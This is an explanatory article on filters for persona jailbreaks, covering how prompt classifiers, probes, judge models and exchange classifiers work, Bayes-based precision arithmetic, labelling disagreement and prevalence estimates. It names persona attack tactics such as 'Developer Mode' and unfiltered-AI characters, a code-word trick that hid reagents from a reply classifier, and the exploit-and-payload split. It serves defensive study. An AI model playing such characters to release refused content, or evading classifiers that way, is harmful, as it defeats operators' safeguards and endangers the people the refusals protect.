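# False alarms and base rates in filters for persona jailbreaks

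## How persona jailbreak filters work and why rare attacks produce false alarms

A persona jailbreak is a prompt that assigns an AI model a character or fictional role to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to build a bomb. Because asking outright usually fails, some users tell the model to play a character who follows no rules, then put the request to that character. The tactic needs no technical background (Johnson, 2024, *Generation, Detection, and Evaluation of Role-play based Jailbreak attacks*), which helps explain why it persists.

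Many operators of AI services add a filter as a second line of defence. A filter is any classifier that scores a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation and flags anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A flag means the filter has classified the item as an attack, regardless of what the operator does next.

Most people who ask a model to play a character want nothing forbidden. A novelist asks for a chapter in the voice of a poisoner who feels no remorse. Someone running a role-playing game wants the model to play a tyrant and never break character. Someone using a chatbot as a friend or partner asks it to keep the same sardonic personality every evening and to stop mentioning that it is an AI. Their prompts all have the features of an attack, including an assigned identity, a backstory, an instruction to stay in character, and sometimes a character with repellent views. An attacker,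 however, wants something that would still be dangerous without the story.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, based partly on 1,364 conversations in which 48 participants tried to jailbreak an Italian language model. One family, impersonation and fiction, includes casting the model as a criminal or an unfiltered AI, placing a harmful request inside a story or a joke, and presenting the request as research or as a move in a game. If the request is harmless, the same descriptions fit prompts from novelists and game masters. Legitimate prompts that share the wording or form of an attack are lookalike prompts, which researchers often call hard negatives.

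Whether a prompt is a persona jailbreak depends on its purpose, which the text may not reveal, and people disagree about which purposes should count. Johnson faced a similar problem when training classifiers to predict, from the role-play set-up alone and before any harmful request, whether the set-up would get past a model's refusals. Most of the designs could not do this accurately, so the amount of the conversation a filter receives matters a good deal.

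### What each kind of filter reads

The kind of filter that needs the least computing power is a small classifier that reads only the prompt. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for two open-source classifiers of that name, describes models with 22 million and 86 million parameters, far fewer than the chatbots they guard. Each labels a piece of text benign or malicious. In Meta's example, a greeting scores 0.001 and an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The classifier can take in 512 tokens at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan each one. This causes problems for long role-play prompts, such as a game master's notes on an imaginary kingdom, which can run to thousands of words. Because the classifier scores each segment separately, it may miss a connection between a character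 described in one segment and a request made in another, and every extra segment gives a harmless prompt one more chance to set off a false alarm.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes at every token, instead of on the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model computes these numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. A probe can also keep scoring while the model writes its reply. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* a probe with about 350,000 parameters that updates its score at every token and carries forward information from earlier tokens. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful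 passages, compared with 72.7% for a second language model that read the text.

Both teams were trying to detect help with cyberattacks, so their results apply to persona jailbreaks only by analogy. However, Kramár and colleagues report that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and this weakness seems likely to carry over because fiction and games tend to be long.

An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge the text. In principle, such a model can take a request's purpose into account, while a small classifier may react to its wording. The best evidence on this comes from *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compares 33 filters from 17 developers. The study used 13 jailbreak techniques, including persona and role-play, and applied the same techniques to harmless requests. Dedicated jailbreak detectors flagged those harmless requests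 at a median rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. Because the test prompts deliberately imitate attacks, neither figure measures how often a filter would misfire on ordinary traffic. The gap does support the paper's explanation that dedicated detectors respond more to an attack's form than to its intent.

The judge costs more and takes longer. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every conversation using a judge as capable as the model it guards could double the operator's bill. The judge's behaviour also depends on its instructions. When Waibl and colleagues replaced a one-line instruction with a longer one in a test on undisguised requests, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while that of GPT-5.2 fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. If a judge answers only yes or no, the operator can't adjust its threshold except by rewriting the instructions.

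The last kind of filter reads the reply. This is useful for role-play, because the reply shows whether the poisoner's chapter is only fiction or contains usable instructions. But a classifier that reads only the reply can miss what the words stand for. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which looks innocent to a classifier that can't see the prompt. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

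Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, by having people try to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against an older system that used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. They found 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, about half the rate, though it needed roughly 50% more computation. The comparison is uncertain because 2 is such a small count, and weapons questions are again only an analogy for persona jailbreaks. But the reason for reading the prompt and reply together also applies to fiction, since a story can supply the code words.

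### Four outcomes and an invented service

Each screened conversation ends in one of four ways, whichever of these filters an operator installs. The filter can flag an attack (a caught attack), let an attack through (a missed attack), flag a legitimate conversation (a false alarm), or let a legitimate conversation through (a correct pass).

An invented service makes the arithmetic concrete. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100,000 are role-play or fiction, and 1,000 of those 100,000 are persona attacks. The filter screens all million conversations. It catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate conversations. All these figures are made up for the sake of the calculation. One day then looks like this:

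| Invented service, one day | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona attacks | 900 caught attacks | 100 missed attacks | 1,000 |
| Legitimate conversations | 9,990 false alarms | 989,010 correct passes | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Two of the rates are each calculated from a single row. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. In other fields it is called sensitivity, recall or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the filter flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, here 99%.

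Precision, known in medicine as positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks. The "Flagged" column has 10,890 conversations for the invented filter, and 900 of them are attacks, so the precision is 8.3%. The filter raises about eleven false alarms for every attack it catches.

The filter is working properly. A flag raises the probability that a conversation is an attack from 0.1% to 8.3%. Most flags are still false alarms because legitimate conversations outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces more false alarms than there are attacks. If the filter caught all 1,000 attacks and kept the same false-positive rate, precision would rise only to 9.1%.

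Overall accuracy, the share of conversations that the filter classifies correctly, doesn't show how many of its flags are false alarms. The invented filter has an accuracy of 99.0%, but a filter that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.9%.

The 1% false-positive rate is also an average, and harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks will probably cause more than their share of the false alarms. In the extreme case, the filter flags none of the 900,000 conversations without role-play, and all 9,990 false alarms come from the 99,000 legitimate role-play conversations. It would then wrongly flag about one in ten of those conversations.

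### The general formula

The same counting works for any service. Let *N* be the number of items that the filter screens, and let π be the prevalence, or base rate: the share of all screened items that really are attacks. There are then *N*π attacks and *N*(1−π) legitimate items. Write *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. The filter catches *dN*π attacks and raises *fN*(1−π) false alarms. Precision is the caught attacks divided by all the flags, and because *N* appears in every term it cancels:

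precision = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1−π))

For the invented service, *d* is 0.9, *f* is 0.01 and π is 0.001. The numerator is 0.0009 and the denominator is 0.0009 + 0.00999, or 0.01089, so the precision is again 8.3%. Because *N* cancels out, a service with the same rates and ten times the traffic would have the same precision but ten times as many false alarms.

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The prevalence is the probability before the evidence arrives, and the flag is the evidence. A rearrangement shows more plainly what drives the answer:

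caught attacks / false alarms = (*d* / *f*) × (π / (1−π))

The first bracket describes the filter and the second describes the traffic. In the invented service, the filter is 90 times as likely to flag an attack as a legitimate conversation, but there are 999 legitimate conversations for every attack, so most flags are false alarms. A developer can measure *d* and *f* on a set of test prompts, but prevalence depends on the service's traffic, so testing the filter alone can't determine it.

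### Why people misread the detection rate

A filter with "90% detection" flags 90% of attacks, but it is easy to conclude that 90% of its flags are attacks. This mistake is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which is judging what a piece of evidence means while ignoring how common the thing it points to is. Specialists in intrusion detection, who watch computer networks for break-ins, met the problem long before anyone built filters for language models.

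Examples from other kinds of test show that a 90% detection rate alone isn't enough to work out how many positive results are right. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023) gives a mammogram example with a 90% detection rate, a prevalence of 1% and a false-positive rate of 9%, where about 9% of positive results are right. *Measuring people’s covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* (2023) describes a breathalyser that detects 90% of drunk drivers. If one driver in ten has been drinking and half of the sober drivers also test positive, 16.7% of positive results are right.

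Even experienced professionals often misjudge how likely a positive result is to be correct. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, psychologists who study reasoning about risk, gave 24 experienced physicians the figures for a bowel cancer screening test: a prevalence of 0.3%, a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 3%. They asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to have cancer. The correct answer is about 5%, but the physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015). When another 24 physicians received the same information as counts of patients, 16 answered correctly.

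Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies, meaning whole numbers of cases that preserve the size of each group. Of the invented service's 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 are attacks. The filter flags 900 of these and 9,990 of the other 999,000 conversations, so attacks make up 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, or about 8%. The calculation needs no separate step for prevalence because the counts already reflect how common attacks are.

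The benefit of counts is well established, but smaller than the physicians' result might suggest. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's original 1995 experiments, as reported in *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), 48% of answers were correct with counts and 22% with probabilities. A later meta-analysis found about 24% and 4%. In both cases, more than half of the answers were wrong even with counts. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found that many people turned the counts back into percentages before calculating, which brought back the difficulty the counts had removed.

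Researchers disagree about why counts help. Some think human minds adapted to encountering events one at a time, so counts suit them better than percentages. Others think counts help because they make clear which group is part of which, and that any equally clear presentation would work as well. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, think the debate over formats has drawn attention away from how people learn to reason this way. They point out that training and diagrams improve performance even when the problem is still stated in probabilities.

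This research used medical tests and textbook puzzles, so it applies to operators of AI filters only by analogy. But someone choosing a filter faces the same calculation as the physicians, usually with less information, because a quoted detection rate doesn't show how common attacks are. Many people get the calculation wrong even when given the counts, so a report on a filter should show the counts and also do the division, putting "8.3% of flags are right" next to "90% detection".

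## Deciding what counts as an attack

Prevalence, the detection rate and precision all depend on which conversations count as attacks, and people label them differently. Suppose a user pastes in a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play an AI in "Developer Mode" with no rules, then asks for the capital of Peru. The wrapper (the text that sets up the character) is a real jailbreak, but the question is harmless.

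### The wrapper or the request inside it

Under a form rule, a question about Peru is an attack if it is wrapped in text that tells the model to drop its rules. Under an intent rule, a prompt is an attack only if the wrapper contains a harmful request, so flagging the question about Peru is a false alarm.

Meta defines attacks by their form. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the documentation for the larger of its two classifiers, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Microsoft's documentation for its Prompt Shields filter also describes role-play attacks by their form. The description covers telling the system to act as a persona without the usual limits, but also giving it human qualities "such as emotions, thoughts, and opinions", which people who use a chatbot as a companion do all the time.

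The survey *SoK* (2026) instead bases its formal definition on intent. An attacker turns a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a new prompt, and the attack succeeds if the reply fulfils the original request. Under this definition, the question about Peru can't be an attack, because the model would have answered it anyway. Waibl and colleagues likewise label harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers as benign. A year earlier, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) had found no consensus on how filters should treat such prompts and left them out of their score in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*.

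The definition of an attack can change the measured precision of the same filter. Suppose that 1,800 of the invented service's 9,990 false alarms are harmless questions in jailbreak wrappers. Under an intent rule, which doesn't count those questions as attacks, 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or 8.3%. Under a form rule, which does, 2,700 are correct, or 24.8%.

The main argument for an intent rule is that an odd prompt does no harm if the answer is harmless. A filter that followed a form rule perfectly would still interrupt many people who wanted nothing dangerous, and it would miss harmful requests that took an unfamiliar form. Mariaccia and colleagues found that some specialised filters caught almost none of the attacks that used a technique new to them.

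The argument for a form rule is that wrappers are reusable. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, divide a malicious prompt into an exploit, which gets past the model's training, and a payload, which is the harmful request. Anyone with a working exploit can attach a different payload later, so a harmless question in a wrapper may be a test run. There is weak evidence that people do this. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a manual check of conversations from hacking events and from a site where users shared their wildest chats. Most were not jailbreak attempts. The researchers thought many users were testing the system before a later attempt, but they didn't follow those users to find out.

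The early warning a wrapper gives is a good reason to log it, which is one of the uses Meta suggests for its classifiers, but it doesn't justify counting a harmless question as an attack. An operator can record separately whether a prompt has a wrapper and whether it is an attack. *CourtGuard* (2026) similarly notes that one test set loses information when its separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals are reduced to a single verdict of safe or unsafe. The invented service counts by intent, so each of its 1,000 persona attacks contains a request that the model would refuse without the persona.

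An operator could use a test from Piet and colleagues to decide which wrappers to log. They remove the payload from a suspicious prompt and insert ten known harmful requests in turn, each asking for a different type of harm. If a small model's replies contain at least five of these types, they classify the wrapper as a jailbreak. A long story that only steers the model towards one kind of dark content produces the same kind of reply each time, so it isn't classified as a jailbreak.

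### Attempts and successes

An operator must also decide whether an attempt counts as an attack if the model refuses it. Waibl and colleagues think filters should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not it works. Piet and colleagues accept either label from their prompt detector for failed attempts, since the model has already resisted them.

Counting every attempt as an attack, rather than only the successful ones, can make the number of attacks several times larger. Giarrusso and colleagues report that in the Italian exercise described earlier, where every participant was trying to break the model, 696 conversations used impersonation or fiction and 105 of them succeeded. At that rate, about 150 of the invented service's 1,000 daily attempts would succeed.

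Johnson and Kagal at MIT built the role-play classifiers mentioned earlier, which mostly failed to predict whether a prompt would succeed. In *Detection, Creation, and Evaluation of Role-Play based Jailbreak Attacks*, they started with about 75 known role-play jailbreaks and had GPT-3.5 write more. They tried each new prompt with 15 to 20 harmful requests and labelled it 1 if any reply was a jailbreak and 0 if none was. Successful prompts joined the pool of examples that GPT-3.5 imitated in the next round. They then trained six kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart.

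To understand the poor results, Johnson and Kagal compared the generated prompts with known jailbreaks. The average similarity score was 0.77 both for prompts that had worked and for prompts that had failed. They concluded that it was "not evidently clear" what made a role-play prompt successful, and that the task probably needed much more data. Replies were far easier to judge, and one of their statistical classifiers identified jailbroken replies with 98% accuracy.

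Labels based on whether a prompt succeeded may be part of the problem. A prompt that worked once in 20 tries has the same label as one that worked every time, and a prompt that failed 20 times might have worked on the next request. Success also depends on the model. Johnson and Kagal report that GPT-4 rejected 78.1% of role-play attacks, GPT-3.5 Turbo 39.7% and Gemini Pro 8.2%. A filter trained on success labels could therefore go out of date when the operator changes the model, even if users keep sending the same prompts.

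Later work had more success using the model's activations instead of the text. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict which would work. The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the five models, compared with 50% for guessing. On types of attack left out of training, their accuracy often fell below chance. This suggests that a probe can learn which familiar attacks work on a particular model, but not what makes jailbreaks succeed in general.

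Attempts are therefore the more practical target for a filter that reads only prompts. For a filter that also reads replies, successes are still worth recording because they show how often attackers get what they want. But a harmless reply doesn't prove that the wrapper is weak. Piet and colleagues point out that the payload may have been too mild to produce anything harmful, or that the tool checking the reply may have made a mistake.

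### Dark fiction and usable detail

Some role-play is hard to label even after an operator has settled these questions. Dark themes alone don't make an attack, since models will usually write a murder scene, or a narrator who enjoys one, without being tricked into it. Automated labeling can miss this distinction. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a toxicity classifier scores both the user's text and the model's text above 0.5, so a horror story could easily be counted as one.

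Whether sexual fiction counts as an attack depends on the operator's policy. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 prompts that an earlier collection had marked as jailbreaks and confirmed only about 900. They excluded another 1,036, mostly long role-play stories written to draw out explicit content, because users couldn't combine them with other harmful requests. Many of those stories would be persona jailbreaks on a service that forbids explicit content, but ordinary use on a service for adult fiction.

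A villain's dialogue is usually harmless too, since a character can threaten and gloat without giving readers anything they could use to do harm. The exceptions are passages whose words are harmful in themselves, such as a scam email or a recruiting speech for a racist movement. These work just as well outside the novel, so a reviewer has to judge them as if the story weren't there.

Requests for stories with technical detail need a test of how usable that detail is. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has such a test for replies, which counts a jailbreak as successful only if the reply carries out the request and is relevant to the attacker's goal. If the request needs deep technical detail, the reply must also be specific and consistent enough for an expert to judge its accuracy. A story in which a poisoner mentions a bitter white powder doesn't meet that standard, but one in which he recites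 a complete method with quantities probably does.

A novelist who sincerely wants a correct recipe for realism is asking for the same text as an attacker, and the text would be just as dangerous. In practice, reviewers applying an intent rule have to judge the content requested, because they can't see what the user means to do with it.

Researchers often avoid this difficulty by writing the attacks themselves. Mariaccia and colleagues describe using a language model to turn a request for a cult indoctrination plan into a request for help with a novel. They know the result is an attack because they know the original request. An operator sees only the request about the novel, which could have come from a real novelist.

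### How far reviewers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic such as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one answer is much more common than the other. *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of real prompts from a public chatbot, reports 96.11% agreement on whether prompts were toxic. But only 7.22% of the prompts were toxic, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 86.6% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is (96.1 − 86.6) / (100 − 86.6), or about 0.71.

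Reviewers agree fairly well on whether a jailbreak worked. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 for three reviewers of 100 replies, and *AI Security Leaderboard* reports 0.80 for two reviewers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports 0.82 on a similar measure for 400 replies labelled as failures, partial successes or successes.

People agree less on whether a prompt or reply is harmful than on whether a model refused. In *WildGuard* (2024), three reviewers had a kappa of 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for reply harm and 0.72 for refusal. The test set deliberately includes harmless prompts with alarming words, which may explain some of the gap, but a filter for role-play will also receive many prompts like that.

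Reviewers can also agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers assessed 40 replies, and their agreement score was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe. The score fell to 0.63 on whether the reply enabled harm and 0.54 on whether it made harm seem legitimate. A villain's speech may well make harm seem legitimate without enabling it, so a policy that depends on this difference will probably produce less consistent labels.

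Even a single annotator doesn't always label the same reply the same way. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator relabelled 124 replies and gave the same answer for 93% of them. The annotator also labelled 341 replies on which an automated grader's five judgements had differed, and agreed with the grader's final label no more often than chance. Most of these replies were deliberately chosen because they were hard to label, but operators most need reliable labels for such cases.

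### Small labelling errors swamp rare attacks

Suppose reviewers read every conversation in the invented service and wrongly mark 0.5% of the legitimate ones as attacks. With 999,000 legitimate conversations a day, they would produce 4,995 false attack labels and at most 1,000 true ones. Attacks would seem about six times as common as they are, and at least 83% of the attack labels would be wrong.

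The false labels would also make a good filter appear to miss most attacks. The invented filter catches 900 of the 1,000 real attacks and, if its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', flags about 50 of the 4,995 mislabelled conversations. Its measured detection rate would be 950 of 5,995, or 16%, although its real rate is 90%. If the same dark stories mislead both the filter and the reviewers, the measured rate will be higher, but only because more false alarms count as catches.

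An error rate of 0.5% may be optimistic. The *ToxicChat* annotators disagreed on 3.9% of prompts. When two annotators disagree, at least one is wrong, so the average annotator was wrong on at least 1.9% of prompts. Judging toxicity is a different task, and the errors include toxic prompts that annotators missed, but there is no obvious reason to expect reviewers of role-play to do much better.

Labelling attacks as legitimate can also distort a filter's measured error rate. Piet and colleagues took their legitimate examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They read the 1,200 prompts that had led a model to produce toxic replies and found 54 jailbreaks, about 0.27% of the whole set. If they had left those labelled as legitimate, a filter that caught all 54 would have seemed to have a false-positive rate of at least 0.27%, nearly three times the 0.1% rate at which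 they report some of their main results.

Reviewing only flagged conversations produces far fewer false labels. At the same 0.5% error rate, reviewers would mislabel about 50 of the invented service's 9,990 false alarms as attacks, compared with up to 900 true attacks. However, flagged conversations are the most likely to look like attacks, so reviewers may make more mistakes. At a 10% error rate, they would mislabel 999 false alarms, which is more than the number of true attacks. Reviewers also wouldn't see the attacks that the filter missed.

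A second reviewer helps if the two make unrelated mistakes. If each mislabels 0.5% of legitimate conversations, both would then be wrong on about 25 of the 999,000. But a convincing villain may fool both, so the real number will probably be higher.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

A filter's error rates and the prevalence of attacks also depend on whether the filter scores each message, each conversation or each account. A 1% false-positive rate means something different in each case. If the invented service's conversations averaged ten messages and each attack took three, 0.1% of conversations would be attacks but only 0.03% of messages.

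A per-message filter has many chances to misfire in a long conversation. If *f* is the false-positive rate for one message and errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* messages is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the filter wrongly flags 1% of messages, it would flag 63% of legitimate 100-message role-plays at least once. At 0.1%, it would flag 9.5%. Checking every message may improve the detection of attacks less, because attacks can be short. The conversations collected by Giarrusso and colleagues averaged 2.95 adversarial prompts, although participants had only a two-hour session.

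Errors within a conversation are unlikely to be independent, because the character, setting and writing style stay the same. If a filter scores the whole conversation at each turn, most of its input is also the same each time. Suppose the invented filter wrongly flags no messages in 90% of long role-plays and 10% of messages in the rest. Its average rate is still 1% per message, but it would flag only about 10% of 100-message role-plays at least once, rather than the 63% expected if errors were independent. If it flagged either every message in a conversation or none, the figure would be 1%.

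Correlation concentrates false alarms on fewer people, but the average is still one per 100 messages. In the example, a user whose story belongs to the troublesome 10% would get about ten false alarms in one conversation, and probably more in the next chapter. Counting flags by account therefore needs care, because repeated flags may come from a persistent attacker or from a novelist with a consistent style.

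## Estimating how common attacks and legitimate role-play are

To predict how a filter will behave, an operator needs to know what share of its traffic is role-play or fiction and what share is attacks. Published figures for role-play range from 0.4% to 52%, because services attract different users and researchers count different things. Figures for attacks are scarcer and harder to interpret.

### Role-play and fiction by type of service

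Role-play is a small part of what people do with general-purpose assistants. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages into 24 categories. Games and role play made up 0.4%, and the separate category of writing fiction made up 1.4%. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so 0.4% would be roughly 10 million messages a day. The sample left out banned accounts, deleted conversations and anyone who gave an age under 18, and role-play may be more common in all three. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the leading uses a year later were still practical guidance, writing and looking for information.

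Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations. But this was a study of emotional use, so the researchers first removed requests for stories and fictional dialogue. They also counted a role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. A novelist who asked for one villain's monologue would not appear in the figure. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, which probably sends some users elsewhere.

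Some people who want role-play may use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to hundreds of models. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, but only a small share of Claude's, where programming and technology made up more than 80%. The role-play category is broad and includes adult content and creative dialogue. A classifier labeled about 0.25% of traffic, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

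The 52% share of tokens can't be compared with the 0.4% share of ChatGPT messages, because counting tokens gives long conversations much more weight. A chat model normally rereads the whole conversation whenever the user sends a message, so the opening of a long role-play counts again at every turn. If 1% of a service's conversations were role-plays of 20 exchanges, every other conversation were a single exchange, and all exchanges were the same length, role-play would make up 17% of messages and 68% of tokens. Chatterji and colleagues took only one message from each conversation they sampled, so a role-play of 200 messages counted no more than a single question. Their 0.4% is therefore closer to a share of conversations.

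*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the best public record of individual conversations. It contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, collected from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to read the start of each of the 573,453 English conversations, and found that users asked for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica, in 34% of them.

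Among users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share of conversations fell from 34% to 7.1%. The 34% figure is relevant to a filter that screens every conversation, while 7.1% is a better guide to how many people might run into a false alarm. Both figures may be too high for an ordinary service, because WildChat required no account, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited content.

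The available figure for companion apps comes from Gupta and colleagues, who report that Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, has more than 20 million users a month. This doesn't show what share of conversations are role-play, but the operator of such an app can reasonably assume that nearly all of them are. Role-play and fiction make up 10% of the invented service's conversations, a larger share than in ChatGPT and a smaller one than in WildChat.

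### Jailbreak attempts in real conversations

The most direct count of attacks comes from *ToxicChat*, whose annotators labelled 1.75% of 10,166 prompts as jailbreaks. The prompts came from the public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, during two weeks in spring 2023. The annotators saw only the first message of each conversation, so they couldn't count users who introduced a character later.

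The 1.75% may also be too high for an operator that defines attacks by intent. All three examples in the paper's appendix assign the model a character: an uncensored Stephen King, a chatbot called Peebo with no ethical restrictions, and an immoral AI called JailBreak. The Peebo and JailBreak prompts don't ask the character for anything in particular, so under the rule used for the invented service they would be wrappers to log, not yet attacks. The figure also depends on the operator's policy on sexual content, since *CourtGuard* found many borderline sexual prompts in the collection that different safety standards would judge differently.

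Zhao and colleagues searched the WildChat conversations for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, many of them exact copies of text circulating online, and found 9,845 occurrences. That would be 0.95% of conversations if each occurrence was a separate conversation, or 0.37% of exchanges if each was a single exchange. Both figures leave out jailbreaks that used other wording. But about two-thirds of the occurrences came from three prompts named Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan, and on a service for adult fiction these might not be attacks.

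The jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found in WildChat give a lower figure, about 0.27%. The researchers looked only at prompts with toxic replies, so they would have missed most attempts that the model refused.

Collections of jailbreak prompts from forums can't fill the gap, because they don't show how many times people used each prompt or how many ordinary conversations took place in the same period. In WildChat, the Narotica prompt appeared 3,903 times and came from only 211 users. A forum collection would list it once, next to prompts that nobody ever tried. Even a full record of conversations can mislead if it comes from an unusual setting. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* draws on two years of hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, where the share of attacks depended on who attended and what the organisers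 asked them to do. Forum collections do provide phrases to search for in real traffic, and such a search gives a minimum number of wrappers.

None of these counts isolates persona attacks, so any range for them involves guesswork. In the Italian exercise, about half of the conversations used impersonation or fiction. If the same share applied to the jailbreaks in WildChat and ToxicChat, the figures of 0.27% and 1.75% would fall to roughly 0.14% and 0.9%. Both collections come from free, anonymous chatbots in 2023 and 2024, although researchers still use them as stand-ins for live traffic, as in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026). A service that requires accounts and bans repeat offenders probably gets fewer attacks, perhaps a tenth as many.

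A sensible starting range is therefore 0.01% to 1% of conversations, with the upper end based on data and the lower end on judgement. For the invented service, that would be 100 to 10,000 persona attacks a day. Even this wide range rules out some bad plans, but an operator will have to narrow it using data from its own traffic.

### Estimating prevalence from an imperfect filter

The share of conversations that a filter flags depends on the filter as well as on the traffic, which limits its use as an estimate of how common attacks are. When Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over the same WildChat messages, one flagged 8.12% of users' messages and the other 6.05%, and only 3.73% were flagged by both.

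If the error rates of a filter are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. The flagged share is the denominator of the precision formula, in which *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and π the prevalence:

flagged share = *d*π + *f*(1 − π)

Solving for π gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction, which they use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

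π = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The invented filter flags 1.089% of conversations, so the correction gives (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

It comes out right because the error rates of an invented filter are known exactly. Suppose instead that the filter flagged 1.2% of a day's conversations, still with a detection rate of 90%, and that the operator wasn't sure of the false-positive rate:

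| False-positive rate assumed | Estimated prevalence | Attacks per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.34% | about 3,400 |
| 1.0% | 0.22% | about 2,200 |
| 1.1% | 0.11% | about 1,100 |
| 1.2% | 0% | none |

Raising the assumed false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points halves the estimate, and raising it by 0.2 points reduces the estimate to zero. If the assumed rate is above 1.2%, the estimate is negative, a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only from 0.22% to 0.25%.

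To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an operator would need to test the filter on about 38,000 conversations known to be legitimate. Even then, the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from 0.11% to 0.34%. The test conversations also have to resemble the service's own traffic. If the operator measures the false-positive rate on plain questions and then screens a lot of fiction, the real rate will probably be higher, and the formula will count the extra false alarms as attacks.

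The correction works far better for common content. When Gupta and colleagues checked their fiction classifier against 300 hand-labelled conversations, 97% of its positive labels were right and it found 94% of the fiction. Given the 34% share, this implies a false-positive rate of about 1.6%. The correction raises the share of fiction from 34% to 35%, and an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate would change the result by less than one point. An operator can therefore measure its share of fiction quite well with an ordinary classifier, but may not be able to tell by the same method whether it has any persona attacks.

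### How many conversations to review

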